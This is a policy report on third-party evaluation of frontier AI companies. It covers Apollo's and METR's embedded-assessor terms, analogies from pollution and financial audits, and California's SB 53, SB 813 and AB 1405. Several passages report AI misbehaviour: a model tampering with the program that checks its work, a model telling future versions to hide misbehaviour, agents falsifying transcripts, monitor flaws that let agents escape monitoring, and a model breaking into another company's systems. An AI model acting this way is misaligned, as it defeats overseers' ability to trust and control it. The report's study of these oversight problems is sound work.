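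Conflict-of-interest rules matter a great deal for METR, which has staff inside Anthropic. Assessors disclose such ties, and a cooling-off period makes them wait before taking work that could create a conflict, such as a job with a competitor. A long wait would protect secrets but leave far fewer people to do the checking. If assessors had to wait six months after every four-month assignment, for example, they could spend only 40 per cent of their time on assignments.

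Apollo has a potential conflict as well, because it has worked with OpenAI on the training it will now assess. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists earlier joint projects, including a test of OpenAI's methods for preventing scheming, which is when a model covertly pursues goals its developers didn't intend. This experience makes Apollo better at the job but may also make it slower to see faults in methods it helped examine.

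A disclosure period gives the company time to act on a finding before the assessor publishes it. This makes sense for a security hole that attackers could use, but less sense for a finding that earlier training rewarded bad behaviour, since nobody can exploit that by reading about it. With a long delay, the public would also learn the findings about a model only after OpenAI had replaced it.

### What happens when an employee tells Apollo something

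Under the most unusual term, Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently, according to an Apollo statement quoted by Mowshowitz. In earlier reviews, METR used attestations to fill gaps in what it could check, but here some information also cannot be published without one.

Suppose Larkfield, the invented company, has let assessors in on these terms. An engineer tells one of them that a scoring error in March gave a model full marks for switching off a monitor, and that the model trained on the faulty task for two weeks.

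The assessor must first consider whether she is allowed to have this conversation. OpenAI selects the employees Apollo can talk to, though Apollo can suggest candidates. If someone who isn't on the approved list approaches Apollo, the assessors must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. Under these terms, an unapproved engineer at Larkfield couldn't pass on the story in private.

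If the engineer is on the list, the assessor looks for her own evidence. She might find the faulty task in the training code, or records from March showing that the model switched off the monitor and got full marks. If she does, she has established the finding independently and can publish it, although Larkfield may still redact confidential details.

The March records might also fall outside the period the agreement covers, in which case she asks Larkfield to attest that the error occurred. If Larkfield does, she can report the error, but readers should treat it as the company's statement, because she hasn't confirmed how long the error lasted or how much it affected the model.

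If Larkfield declines, she can't publish what the engineer said. She can write that she asked for an attestation, that Larkfield refused, and that she therefore can't tell whether training rewarded subversion. Her readers won't hear about the monitor or the two weeks. They also won't know whether Larkfield refused because the story was false, involved a trade secret, or was embarrassing.

There are good reasons for some rule of this kind. Engineers can misremember or know only part of what happened, and a company should be able to correct an error before it appears in a public report. OpenAI also has a legal reason to be careful about what its staff tell outsiders. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that California sued the company the same week. The state's lawyers would presumably read any report closely.

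But the attestation rule restricts the assessor more than a right to comment on drafts would, because it can block a true statement that no surviving document supports. It may also expose the source. When the assessor asks Larkfield to confirm a scoring error in March, Larkfield knows somebody told her about it and has the list of people she was allowed to talk to.

### Why Apollo wants to describe its own limits

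OpenAI agreed to let Apollo publicly describe the conditions and limitations of Apollo's work. Apollo called this consent an essential part of the pilot and refers to such disclosure as "meta-transparency". An assessor with this right can tell readers what it asked for and didn't get, even when it can't say what the missing material contains.

The right to disclose an assessment's limits matters because a report that hides them can mislead people even if every sentence in it is true. "We found no subversion in the runs we examined" is much less reassuring if the company picked three runs than if the assessor saw them all. Under the 2025 contract extract that made the terms confidential, an assessor might have had to leave out how many runs it saw and who chose them. Apollo Research can now report which questions it couldn't assess, when OpenAI declined an attestation, and how redactions affected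 its conclusions.

OpenAI has also agreed not to withhold material from Apollo merely because it is unfavourable, though it may do so if providing the material is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property, as UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reported. The same principle applies to redactions. But a document can be both unfavourable and commercially sensitive, and an assessor who hasn't seen it can't judge which reason led OpenAI to withhold it.

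Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), published seven weeks before the agreement, argued that meaningful testing requires access equivalent to an employee's. It pointed out that tests of a finished model could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) added that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. Apollo accepted less than it had called for, and described the pilot as a first step towards broader rights.

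### Did training reward subversion?

Apollo Research will assess four claims about OpenAI's models: that training did not incentivise subversion, that strong tests do not elicit it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI would detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) defines subversion as a model's attempt to undermine the alignment or control mechanisms that apply to it or its successors. Apollo's first report will cover the claim about training.

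In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. Suppose a model tries a hard programming task eight times. It works honestly in six attempts and passes two of them. In the other two, it tampers with the program that checks its work and passes both. If a pass earns one point, the average score is 0.5 overall, 0.33 for the honest attempts and 1 for the tampering attempts. Training will therefore push the model towards tampering, even though nobody at the company wanted that.

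To support the claim, Apollo would need several kinds of evidence, and its agreement restricts each of them.

| Evidence | What it could show | Limit on Apollo's access |
|---|---|---|
| Training tasks and scoring rules | Whether subversion could score higher than honest work | Only code and data relevant to the agreed claims |
| Records of attempts, with reasoning and scores | Whether attempts that involved subversion did score higher | Only agreed models and periods, and reasoning only where available |
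| Checkpoints | Whether the tendency grew during training | Only those OpenAI selects |
| Records of changes during training | Whether staff fixed bad tasks, or taught the model to stop mentioning subversion | OpenAI can withhold material for the three agreed reasons |
| Staff accounts and internal messages | Problems that nobody formally recorded | Approved staff only, and no internal messaging |

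Even with complete records, a random sample could easily miss a rare case of tampering, so assessors have to look for particular signs, such as high scores on tasks the model shouldn't have been able to solve. They also need a way to check that they have all the records, as the Hugging Face investigators did.

Outsiders also need training data to establish whether a company trained a model to do well on a test of shutdown resistance, according to John Steidley of Palisade Research, who is cited in TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*. A model trained for the test may pass it but resist shutdown just as much in other situations.

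OpenAI's published findings suggest that the claim won't hold for every model. After the Hugging Face breach, the company concluded that training had rewarded some cheating and unauthorised communication. UA.News reported that OpenAI also found that GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions during training for future versions of itself to hide errors and misbehaviour from users. Apollo and OpenAI had also found that as reinforcement learning progresses, models can increasingly favour what the grader rewards over what users ask for. Cheating on a test may fall outside Apollo's definition of subversion, but telling future versions to hide misbehaviour comes much closer to it. Whether Apollo confirms the claim could therefore depend largely on which models and periods the assessment covers.

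### The dismissals and the critics

Between Altman's promise and the November agreements, OpenAI fired three employees who worked on safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the company's technical contact for two of the outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. The three later said they feared OpenAI was backing away from its promise of embedded evaluators, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, an NPR report. Korbak wrote in November that Altman's words had been "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back".

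The NPR report includes OpenAI's defence of the new programme but no reason from the company for the dismissals, so it doesn't establish that Korbak and his colleagues lost their jobs over their dealings with evaluators. In October, Koch (2026), who helps AI whistleblowers, argued in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that the firings exposed the danger of relying on AI companies to police themselves. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, employees who are thinking of telling an assessor something unwelcome will probably remember them.

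Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. She values interviews because employees can point out what an outsider has missed. She also objected that none of the assessors can read Slack, which OpenAI's staff use for internal messages. This is a serious gap because early warnings, like the one an OpenAI team had weeks before the Hugging Face attack, are likely to turn up in staff messages before anyone writes a formal report.

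Mother Jones criticised OpenAI for having the final say over much of what the assessors examine and for giving each assessor different terms. The magazine disclosed that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright. Different terms are reasonable when the tasks differ, but they make the results harder to compare.

Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, replied that the assessors get deep access to the sensitive tools and models that matter most for the claims they are checking. Spokesperson Gaby Raila told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that OpenAI expects to deepen the relationships over time. The company added that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list and can request official statements about things they learned informally.

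These replies answer part of the criticism. Apollo can go beyond the list if OpenAI agrees, and four months of access to training records is much more than most outsiders have had. But employees still can't discuss anything substantive with an assessor without the company's knowledge, even when they are worried and a private conversation would be most valuable. OpenAI could fix this by letting employees contact assessors confidentially, which wouldn't require disclosing any code.

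### Findings from an earlier pilot

Transluce's six-week pilot runs from early December into January, so its results are due in 2027. Apollo's four-month pilot will end no earlier than mid-March, though Apollo may publish its report on training before then.

METR and Redwood Research had already tried a smaller version of this arrangement. From 21 July to 11 August, each sent one researcher to examine the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. The researchers had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff, but OpenAI had them escorted on site, and the devices it issued them stayed in the building.

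The two visitors found several new vulnerabilities, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. Another might have let OpenAI's Codex programming agents get around security restrictions and act with all of a user's permissions. The visitors found these flaws in three weeks, which is good evidence that inside access can improve safety even when it falls well short of an employee's.

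The public learned much less than OpenAI, which received a 61-page report. METR and Redwood had agreed to publish only a broad summary on 22 October. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from that summary, and METR and Redwood had no right to reveal the redactions on their own. In November, Apollo and Transluce obtained better terms that let them tell readers when redactions affect their conclusions.

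OpenAI told the evaluators that it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the patches. METR's planned assessment of the monitors would be an obvious time to check them.

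## Who chooses, pays and checks the auditors

OpenAI and Anthropic chose every evaluator now working inside them, and either company can decide not to invite an evaluator back. This gives evaluators a reason to be lenient, but nobody has measured well how much it affects their reports. Economists were able to measure this effect for pollution auditors in India because a second inspector could return to the same factory and repeat the reading.

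### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat introduced yearly audits for factories likely to pollute heavily. An auditor had to visit three times a year, measure pollutants in the waste water and chimney gas, and report the results to the state's pollution regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

The court had foreseen the conflict of interest. Auditors needed relevant degrees and had to renew their certification every two years. They had to stop auditing a plant after three years, and the regulator could decertify anyone who filed inaccurate reports. These safeguards failed. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors were evidently skipping measurements.

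Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator over two years. Their sample was all 473 plants in two industrial regions that had to use private auditors. They put 233 of the plants, chosen at random, under new rules and left 240 under the old ones. The new rules made four changes:

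- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the work.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

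A one-in-five chance of a repeat check on each reading is a stronger deterrent than it sounds. If the checks are independent, there is an 89 per cent chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) that a college will check at least one of an auditor's ten invented readings.

Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also checked plants audited under the old rules to measure how honestly auditors had reported on them. Auditors had reported that 93 per cent of these plants were within the legal limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found 59 per cent above it. Most of the auditors' figures fell just below the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as within the limit. The new rules reduced such false reports by about 80 per cent.

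Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more violations at the plants under the new rules. They already knew how to do an honest audit, so better training wouldn't have solved the problem.

Six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules than at those under the old rules. A few extremely dirty plants under the old rules account for part of this difference, and limiting their influence reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, because the improvement came from the worst polluters.

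The regulator's penalties probably explain this. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the electricity in more than 70 per cent of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent where it was less than one and a half times the limit. Plants changed their behaviour in response to honest reports when they had reason to fear the consequences. AI companies have had much less to fear. The Belfer Center study found almost no binding government action in response to evaluations.

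### Why nobody knows which change mattered

Every plant under the new rules got all the changes, and the sample was too small to test each one separately. Two results give limited evidence about individual changes. Reported pollution at these plants jumped when the accuracy bonus began, but something else that changed around the same time may have caused it. Auditors also seemed to report more accurately at plants under the old rules when one of their clients had recently had a repeat check.

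Duflo and colleagues think the changes reinforce one another. If nobody checked the readings, an auditor could pocket a higher fee or share it with the plant. If repeat checks were the only change, plants could still look for a lenient auditor. The experiment therefore gives little support to an AI scheme that copies only the central pool.

The blogger gulzar05 (2015) called the old system a "straw-man" and a very bad baseline, because some Indian states already used independent, randomly assigned auditors for small public works. That is a good reason not to expect an 80 per cent improvement elsewhere. Reputation may also keep auditors more honest in AI, where a few well-known organisations do most of the assessments. But AI companies normally still choose their own assessors, which is the part of the old system that the blogger found most absurd.

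Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors across the state in 2015. According to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, software now picks the auditor, so neither the plant nor the regulator has any say, and the plant pays a fixed cost. The audited company can therefore pay for an audit without choosing the auditor.

### Enron and Wirecard

Financial auditors have failed in ways that repeat measurements alone wouldn't have prevented. Enron, an American energy company, used a network of partnerships to hide debts and inflate profits. It went bankrupt in December 2001, weeks after lowering the profits it had reported for 1997 to 2000 by nearly $600 million. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts for those years.

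Andersen knew about many of the partnerships and had advised Enron on some of them for extra fees. In 2000 it earned about $25 million from auditing Enron and $27 million from other work for it. When a specialist in Andersen's internal standards group objected to some of the accounting, Enron complained and Andersen removed him from Enron matters. Andersen said that Enron had also withheld documents about one partnership, so the fees may not explain everything. But an auditor that depended less on Enron's fees would have found it easier to support its specialist.

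EY's failure as auditor of Wirecard, a German payments company, was more basic. Wirecard admitted in June 2020 that €1.9 billion, supposedly held in trust accounts in Asia, probably didn't exist. EY had approved its accounts for about a decade. For several years, EY reportedly relied on documents and screenshots from Wirecard and a trustee without asking the bank in Singapore directly for the balances. EY blamed an elaborate fraud designed to deceive auditors. Wirecard's supervisory board had hired KPMG for a special investigation, and after six months KPMG reported that it couldn't get adequate evidence for much of the business in question.

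Changing who paid EY wouldn't have been enough if EY had still accepted those documents. AI evaluators rely on similar evidence when they accept a company's attestations about training. They also have fewer alternatives, because the company often holds the only records. A cloud provider's bills could help confirm how much computing power the company used, but no outside supplier can confirm what happened during a training run.

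### The American audit supervisor

After Enron, the US Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002. It is a private non-profit corporation supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator. The PCAOB registers firms that audit listed companies, sets standards, inspects samples of their work, and can fine or expel them. It inspects the largest firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years. Most of its money comes from fees paid by listed companies and brokers.

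Listed companies still choose and pay their own auditors. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission supported making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress didn't adopt the idea. The PCAOB's inspections resemble the repeat checks in Gujarat, but the US system lacks Gujarat's random assignment of auditors and central payment.

Research on whether public oversight improved audits is fairly encouraging. In *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, Gipper, Leuz and Maffett compared companies for which oversight began at different times, and found that investors reacted more strongly to earnings news once it had begun. This suggests that investors trusted the figures more, though it doesn't show directly that the figures had become more accurate.

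Defond and Lennox (2017), in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, reported that when inspectors found more faults in a firm's audits of clients' internal controls, the firm went on to issue more adverse opinions about such controls. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* found that, among auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States, those the PCAOB could inspect did better work than those in countries that barred its inspectors. Countries that admit inspectors may differ in other ways, but this result agrees with the other two results.

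Inspections don't remove the commercial pressure on auditors, however. Defond and Lennox point out that stricter audits raise fees and produce more adverse opinions, both of which make clients more likely to dismiss the auditor. They also cite earlier research that found little evidence that American companies change auditors after a bad inspection report. A strict audit firm may therefore lose more clients than a careless one.

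Auditors can also find out in advance which of their audits will be inspected. KPMG hired former PCAOB staff and obtained confidential lists of the audits the PCAOB planned to inspect, which let it review and revise some of the paperwork first. It paid a $50 million penalty in 2019.

### Accrediting AI auditors

Brundage and colleagues propose a similar non-profit "auditor of auditors" for AI. It could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have final approval of its standards. They want a private body because they think it could update its methods as fast as the industry changes. They also want philanthropists, investors, insurers and AI companies to fund public assessments of auditors' work. These assessments could begin before a government sets up the new body.

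Under the proposed accreditation scheme, auditors would earn certificates at several levels, with endorsements for specialties. For instance, an organisation might qualify to test biological safeguards but not the security of model weights. Several organisations could combine their specialties in one audit. Standard contract terms would make it harder for companies to shop for a favourable auditor, and auditors would have to disclose their financial ties.

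Certification alone didn't keep Gujarat's auditors honest, and Andersen and EY were fully licensed. Accreditation can exclude incompetent auditors, and the threat of losing it matters if someone checks their work. A register of AI auditors, such as the one planned in California, is useful mainly as a list of auditors to check.

Repeat checks would be harder to run on AI models than they were in Gujarat, because a second evaluator would need a nearly identical copy of a model that the company might replace within weeks. Evaluators also judge questions that a second measurement can't settle, such as whether a risk is low. A supervisor could still rerun a random sample of tests, or plant known faults in a practice system and see which auditors find them.

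### How METR pays its bills

Unlike Andersen and the Gujarat auditors, METR takes no money from the companies it assesses. It lists foundations, wealthy individuals and Britain's AISI among its donors, and earns a small part of its income from advising the European Union's AI Office. It also refuses donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction.

METR has plenty of money for its size. Its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) suggested that each of its three main areas of work could make good use of about $5 million in 2026. In August 2026, METR announced $71 million in commitments, almost five times the combined total of about $15 million. Some of its funders support it because they worry about advanced AI, so a sceptic might suspect that METR is under pressure to find danger. Its repeated agreement that Anthropic's models posed a low risk is some evidence against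 this.

METR still relies on AI companies for free computing and for access to unreleased models. It could probably pay for some of the computing with the donations it recently received, but it can't buy the access.

Some evaluators have commercial ties to the AI developers whose models they test. Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote RAND's report on model weights, sells model testing to AI developers. Faculty, one of Anthropic's evaluators, belongs to the consulting firm Accenture, which has partnered with Anthropic since December 2025 to sell services based on Claude. Nothing suggests that the partnership has influenced Faculty's work, but Arthur Andersen's consulting for Enron while it audited the company is a good reason for Faculty to disclose how much the partnership is worth to Accenture.

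### A small field with shared staff

METR names 27 technical staff on its website, though the list may not be complete. If each of the six companies that signed the White House document in September admitted six METR evaluators, as Anthropic has, METR would need 36 evaluators. Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, because it can't audit a role it doesn't understand. Few outside organisations could meet that standard for even one frontier developer.

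Much of the relevant expertise comes from the companies. Tom Cunningham, an economist at METR, used to work at OpenAI. People also move the other way. Tomek Korbak went from AISI to OpenAI, and Elizabeth Kelly, who led the American government institute that became CAISI, went to Anthropic. Such moves spread useful knowledge, but an evaluator who hopes to work at a company may hesitate to embarrass it.

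Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods in both directions, and OpenAI's pilot agreements include conflict-of-interest rules. METR says it reduces conflicts where it can and, in its reports on companies, discloses any that remain. Because the field is so small, disclosure is probably the more realistic remedy for now.

Working inside a company can also make auditors less critical of it, even if they never intend to join it. Chiodo told Krywko that auditors who get a desk and go to the staff drinks on Fridays will find it hard to criticise people who have almost become friends. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Yet Chiodo insists that auditors need access to people more than to documents. Rotating the evaluators and having colleagues outside the company review their conclusions would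 help with both problems, but would take more staff.

### The attacks on METR

Evaluators hold information that attackers want to steal. In March 2026, a METR researcher ran AI agents on a personal cloud server that was supposed to require a login. The software, which an AI had largely written, contained a flaw that silently turned the login off. An attacker found the server and asked one of the agents for the key it used to access public models.

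Over the next three weeks, the thief used about $600,000 worth of computing. METR (2026) explained that it hadn't noticed because its own tests often use large amounts. The model's developer had also provided the computing for free, so there was no bill to notice, and METR couldn't set a spending limit on the key. The researcher had no access to sensitive information, which limited the damage.

In May, attackers who appeared to want access to frontier models probed METR's public systems, tried stolen passwords and attempted to trick its staff. Around the same time, a flaw in a public website exposed METR's database of unpublished test results. The database was supposed to contain only results from non-sensitive models, but it also included some sensitive data. An independent researcher found and reported the flaw. The attackers had tried the same website, but METR found no sign that they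 had discovered the flaw or reached any private data.

METR already had precautions against leaks. *How we protect confidential information* (METR, 2026) describes six confidentiality levels and codenames for unreleased models, which only the researchers directly involved may know about. METR also has a SOC 2 Type I certification, but a check of its official systems could easily have missed a researcher's personal server. After the attacks, METR hired a head of security, tightened its rules on personal servers, and separated its public websites from its internal systems.

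### Why companies want to choose

These incidents support one of the companies' main reasons for wanting to choose their own evaluators. A company that shows an evaluator its training methods or an unfiltered model has to trust the evaluator's security. Evaluators might also pass secrets to competitors, even unintentionally, as Anthropic and OpenAI feared in their negotiations.

A careless evaluator can also harm other people. In August 2026, Meta disclosed that its Muse Spark model had broken into another company's systems during a security test. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), Meta blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular", which had given the model internet access. Companies have to answer publicly for such accidents, so they understandably want evaluators they trust, but Meta had chosen Irregular and the mistake still happened.

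Companies also save time by working with people who know their systems. Duflo and colleagues note that a financial auditor needs time to learn a client's books, and suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year in such cases. Companies could also reject an assigned evaluator for a stated reason, such as poor security or work for a competitor, without picking the replacement.

### Five ways to pay

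| Who pays | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The audited company | Money is available at once, and the company bears the cost | The auditor can lose the client over an unfavourable report |
| All developers, through a levy | No single company can cut off an auditor's pay | Somebody must have the power to collect the levy and assign auditors |
| Insurers | They lose money if an audit misses a danger they have insured | They may ignore harms their policies don't cover and keep findings private |
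| Philanthropists | Evaluators need no money from the industry | Donors can leave, and may have strong views of their own |
| Government | The payer is accountable to the public | Budgets, salaries and political priorities can restrict the work |

Philanthropy has worked well for METR, but donors might not want to fund routine audits of every developer for decades. Insurers could help with ordinary losses, such as damage from a faulty AI agent. They are a weaker safeguard against a catastrophe that would bankrupt them too, because they couldn't pay most of the claims. Government money suits work that involves classified information. For regular audits by private firms, a levy to fund the audits and an outside body to assign the auditors would come closest to what worked in Gujarat.

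Suppose Larkfield and its competitors pay into such a fund, and a supervisor has accredited eight audit organisations. Two have recently worked for Larkfield and one is embedded at a competitor, so the supervisor picks one of the other five at random. Larkfield can therefore no longer reward a lenient auditor with more work. The chosen organisation gets a fixed fee and a two-year assignment, and a second organisation repeats a fifth of its tests on a saved copy of the model.

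Larkfield could still give its auditor incomplete logs or delay interviews until the next release. In Gujarat, the regulator could close a plant that failed to submit an audit, or cut off its water and electricity. Larkfield's auditor would need a supervisor who could also penalise the company for withholding records.

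## American state laws and the White House Accord

A law can penalise a company that withholds records, which voluntary agreements rarely allow. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most capable models to assess the risks and put reasonable safeguards in place before release, subject to third-party auditing. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, he agreed that the state couldn't wait for a major catastrophe but emphasised the "evidence dilemma", in which legislators risk locking in rules that don't work if they act early and leaving people exposed if they wait.

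A working group Newsom had convened then proposed a middle course, "trust but verify", in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). According to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025), the group called third-party risk assessments "essential" for better evidence. It also recommended legal protection for evaluators, similar to what computer security testers have. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. It requires much of the disclosure the group recommended, but it doesn't protect evaluators from legal action or require any company to hire them.

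### Who SB 53 covers and what they must publish

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Its text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained such a model or started to. Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers, meaning those that, together with their affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

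The act covers catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The act does not cover, for example, a company's claims about emotional dependence on its chatbot.

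Large developers must publish a framework describing how they approach ten subjects, including the use of third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the safeguards against them, and the protection of unreleased model weights from theft by insiders or outsiders. When a large developer releases a new or substantially modified model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results, and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved".

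A company that used no outside evaluators can comply by saying so. One that used them might need only a sentence, because the act doesn't require it to name the evaluators or to publish how long they had, what they could see or what they concluded.

The act is stricter about promises. A large developer must comply with its own framework, and the state can penalise it if it doesn't. If Larkfield, the invented company from earlier examples, writes that outsiders will test every model before release and then skips the test, it has broken the law. But Larkfield can remove the promise from its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Brundage and colleagues described this problem, in which a company is held to rules it wrote for itself.

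Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. These summaries are confidential and exempt from public records requests.

All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days of discovering them. Theft of model weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If someone stole the weights of Lark-4, Larkfield might not have to report the theft under this rule until somebody was hurt.

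The rule might not have covered the Hugging Face attack either. Loss of control also counts only if it causes death or injury, and nobody was reported hurt. The attack would probably have had to qualify under another heading, which covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls or monitoring. Some of the agents falsified their transcripts, but the deception must also show a materially increased catastrophic risk, and OpenAI could have disputed that it did.

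### Redactions and the five-year rule

A developer may redact the documents it publishes under SB 53 when necessary to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe the nature of each redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

SB 53 doesn't allow a company to redact text just to avoid embarrassment. But it also doesn't require the company to show the unredacted text to an outside reviewer, as Anthropic did with METR, or to file it with the state.

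Suppose Larkfield releases Lark-4 in March 2027. In its report, Larkfield states that an outside evaluator tested the model's biological safeguards for six weeks and found no serious weakness. Larkfield blacks out the next paragraph and explains that the text describes attack methods and could endanger the public. The company must keep the unredacted paragraph until March 2032.

In 2028 an employee tells the state's Attorney General that the evaluator had only four days and found a reusable way around the filters. SB 53 prohibits Larkfield from retaliating against her if her job includes managing such risks and she has reasonable cause to believe the company broke the act. The Attorney General then demands the full report. The hidden paragraph gives the test dates and describes the weakness, so it contradicts the public statement.

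The act forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the company manages it. Only the Attorney General can enforce the penalties, and could sue Larkfield for up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Even for the smallest company the penalties cover, $1 million is less than 0.2 per cent of annual revenue. Bad publicity and lost customers might well cost Larkfield more.

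If the redacted paragraph had also claimed six weeks of testing, keeping it wouldn't have helped show that the claim was false. The redaction rule requires Larkfield to keep what it removed from the report, but not the test logs or the evaluator's emails. The Attorney General could ask for those too, if they still existed. If Larkfield had written "extensive external testing", its statement would also have been harder to prove false, since some people might call four days extensive.

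SB 53 also exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. A company can be wrong about its safeguards without lying, as Anthropic was when its biological-weapons filters weren't running on contractors' traffic. If Larkfield had reasonably believed its filters were running everywhere, the state probably couldn't penalise it for saying so. An auditor who compared the filters' records with the total traffic could still have found the gap.

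Smaller frontier developers are mostly not subject to the penalties. The ban on false statements about catastrophic risk applies to them too, but the penalty clause covers only large developers.

In Larkfield's case, the Attorney General learned about the false statement only because an employee spoke up. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation had warned in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that without a robust duty of third-party verification, the state might enforce the act only in fairly egregious cases.

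*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a later report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, is more favourable. It describes SB 53 as a "critical first step" that empowers government bodies to verify companies' claims. This seems generous, because the act gives the state no right to inspect a company routinely or run its own tests on a model. But the report also calls on California to strengthen its system for evaluating models and to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. It argues that much depends on decisions the state is still making, such as how detailed companies' frameworks must be.

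The Carnegie report also shows how small this field is. It discloses that one contributor has since joined the California office that receives the incident reports, another has joined Anthropic, and one adviser has joined OpenAI.

### California's two laws about auditors

On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed two laws about auditors. SB 813 creates a state designation for "independent verification organisations", auditors that have shown expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. The law gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how auditors apply, what they must show, and how they can lose the designation (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026).

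The agency must consider whether an auditor has enough technical staff, manages its conflicts of interest and is free of the audited company's control. The company can still choose its auditor, as the factories in Gujarat did under the old rules. It may pay the auditor at reasonable market rates, but the fee can't depend on the result. The procedures for suspending or removing auditors must also account for cybersecurity lapses, which the attacks on METR showed to be a real concern.

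SB 813 doesn't require any company to hire one of these organisations or undergo an audit. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed an approved standard is relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case. The company therefore doesn't get the partial protection from liability that Keller Scholl criticised in Fathom's proposal. Companies still have a reason to pay for an audit, because it might help them in court.

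AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors, which the same agency must open by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct the audits AB 1405 covers without registering. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), registered auditors must give the audited company a report with a signed statement that the auditor followed the law. Members of the public can report an auditor's misconduct to the agency, which can investigate, remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the Attorney General.

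The legislature weakened one of the bill's rules on auditor independence before passing it. An earlier draft barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it, and from auditing anyone who had employed them in the previous 12 months. The final version bars them from seeking or accepting a job with the company only during the audit, so they can seek one as soon as it ends. It also bans audits by anyone whose ties would reasonably be expected to impair their independence.

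| | SB 53 | SB 813 | AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to audit | None; large developers must disclose how far they involved outside evaluators | None | None; from 2029, only registered auditors may do the audits it covers |
| Auditor qualifications | None | Criteria on expertise, staff, conflicts and independence, due by 2028 | Registration, with rules on independence, objectivity and integrity |
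| Access to the company | No right for outside evaluators | Left to the company and the auditor | Left to the company and the auditor |
| Publication | Framework and summaries of risk assessments, with explained redactions | The state's criteria; auditors report their methods and funding changes each year to the agency and the legislature | Public register; the audit report goes to the audited company |
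| Enforcement | Attorney General; up to $1 million per violation | The agency can suspend or end a designation | Removal from the register and referral to the Attorney General |

SB 813 and AB 1405 could make it easier to tell a serious auditor from a bad one. But SB 813 requires auditors to report on their methods, not their results, so the public may not learn what they found. The laws also cover many auditors who never work on frontier AI, such as those who check whether a company's software complies with other California rules.

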